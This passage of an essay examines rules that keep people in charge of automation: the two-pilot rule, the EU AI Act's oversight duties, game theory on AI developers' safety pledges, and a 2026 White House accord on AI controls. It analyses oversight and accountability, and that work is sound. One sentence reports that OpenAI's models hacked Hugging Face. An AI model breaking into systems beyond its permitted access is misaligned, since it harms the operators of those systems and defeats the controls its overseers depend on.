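When a ban on computer help in a game is effective, people make every decision. Players have a strong incentive to cheat, because cheating gains them rating points or prizes at honest players' expense. Human-only games are commercially viable because spectators and players care who makes the moves. A hospital has much less to gain from excluding machines, since most patients would not choose a less accurate diagnosis just because a doctor made it unaided.

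### Two pilots in the cockpit

Other rules allow the machine but require people to work alongside it. European rules require at least two pilots on practically every airliner, even though automation does much of the flying. Inspectors can check this by counting the pilots and comparing crew lists, and an airline can't easily hide a missing pilot on a flight with hundreds of passengers.

Airlines would save money with fewer pilots, particularly on long flights, where they carry three or four so that some can rest. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which might reduce a crew of three to two. If only one airline could do this, it would have lower costs than its rivals on the same routes. No airline gains this advantage because the rule against it applies to all of them.

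In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a review of the idea and of a more radical one, using a single pilot for the whole flight. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as having two. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. The resting pilot would need time to wake up and understand the situation. These are problems with the person left in charge, so a better autopilot alone would not solve them.

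The second pilot can change the outcome because both pilots have controls and information, practise emergencies regularly, and can take over within seconds. That makes the rule very different from one that requires an official to sign a machine's recommendations. But a person with that power can also do harm. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard. The agency then recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed the advice the following year.

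Crew rules can change with the evidence. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. New instruments took over much of the engineer's work, and in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new generation of airliners safely. Under the European rule, the second pilot stays until those who want to remove her can show that flights would be as safe without her, so an airline can't drop her just because nothing has gone wrong lately.

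### Article 14 and the person who signs

The European Union's AI Act applies a looser requirement to many more fields. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

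The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready, and presented the delay as part of a wider effort to help European businesses compete. The delay somewhat supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that competitive pressure can influence the people who write the rules, though the duties would also have been hard to enforce without usable standards.

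An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button and trained overseers, but it is much harder to confirm that the overseers judge each case. Most companies will also assess their own systems' compliance before selling them. An employer could save money by giving one overseer so many applications that she only has time to click "approve", and its records would still show a human decision on every application.

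The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €30 million. If it sees a 5% chance of paying the maximum, the expected penalty is €1.5 million, about the yearly cost of 25 overseers at €60,000 each. A company that could save much more than that by reducing oversight would have a financial reason to do so, unless it also feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

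The legal scholar Ben Green made a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. Research gave little reason to think people could do what the policies required. The promise of oversight could also legitimise a flawed system, because an agency could answer every objection by saying that a person made the final decision. That person could then take the blame for a result she had little power to change.

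The results for most of the bail judges support Green's first point, but the reviewers of default judgments improved on their AI assistant, which is evidence against applying the point everywhere. Oversight therefore has to be tested for each task. Green's proposal fits this well, because an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to automate, as the two-pilot rule does.

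Inspectors could test compliance with Article 14 by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested for people who supervise AI agents. If overseers missed most of the errors, their training certificates would be little evidence of effective oversight. Planted errors could also test the Pentagon's demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

*Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes a related mistake that lawmakers make. Worried about what an algorithm does badly, they add a person to the process and assume that the strengths of both will combine. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The person may be there for other reasons as well, such as explaining a decision or taking responsibility for it. A benefits officer who never improves an algorithm's accuracy may still give an applicant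 somebody to argue with. If lawmakers want her for that purpose, the law should give her the time and authority to listen, and shouldn't count her as a safety check.

### Promises between AI developers

No regulator yet sets a common pace for the companies that build the most advanced AI, so their restraint depends mostly on promises. Game theory offers some hope here, because competitors meet repeatedly. Suppose each of the two firms in the first table keeps its checks as long as the other does, and drops them permanently once the other cheats. A cheat earns 13 in one round and 7 in every later one, while an honest firm earns 10 each time. If a firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, honesty pays when

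10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 13 + 7*d* / (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. A firm that values next year at least half as much as this year should keep its promise. If the rival needs two rounds to discover the cheating, the cheat earns 13 twice, and *d* must be at least 0.71. A developer who believes that a short lead would settle the race for good has little reason to care about later rounds at all.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety rules, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company changed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the first table, a firm earns 5 if it is the only one to keep its checks, so the model predicts this change. A pause by one company might also do little for safety if less careful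 developers carried on.

This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise, even at a company that has made safety part of its reputation. It is weaker evidence that competition changes what a company does, because outsiders cannot tell whether the old pledge would ever have led to a pause. They also could not easily have verified that the company was keeping the pledge, because the company itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate. Developers do sometimes pause even when their competitors don't. OpenAI paused some training after its models had hacked Hugging Face, presumably because another such incident would have harmed it more than the delay.

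The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is one of a series of appeals about the speed of AI development. A public letter can show each company that others share its worries, which may make an agreement easier to reach. But a letter doesn't let rivals see what a company is training, and a company that signs and then races ahead loses little except some credibility.

Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators who could report what they saw would shorten the time in which a company could cheat unnoticed. They could confirm whether a company was following its rules, but they could not force it to.

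On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
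- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires a person to approve a model's actions. The board committee could in principle change the outcome by insisting on repairs before a release. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that ignored its committee would face no fine. In the two-firm model, the expected penalty is the company's loss of reputation. The signatories did accept that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

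Verification is the accord's weakest part. The accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and receive a favourable report. It would have met its commitment just as fully as a company that submitted to a thorough examination. Desai's objection is sound, though she runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from stricter requirements.

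A signatory that did the minimum would save time and money and could release its models sooner. Developers outside the accord have the same advantage without breaking any promise, and all six signatories are American. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. They use this estimate to argue against restricting access to AI and for spending more on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. The short lag also limits what the six companies could achieve by slowing down together, since others would soon catch up.

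Since the accord, the government has so far done more to coordinate than to enforce. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February 2027. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on transparency and auditing. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action on either.

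Private auditors are starting to check companies' AI controls. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a certification body, that combines an established security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. Frequent testing could catch a company soon after it weakened its controls. But the accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board committee, and none of its four layers requires the company to publish them. Without seeing the findings, companies can't know whether their rivals are keeping their promises, so each still has a reason to drop its own checks first.
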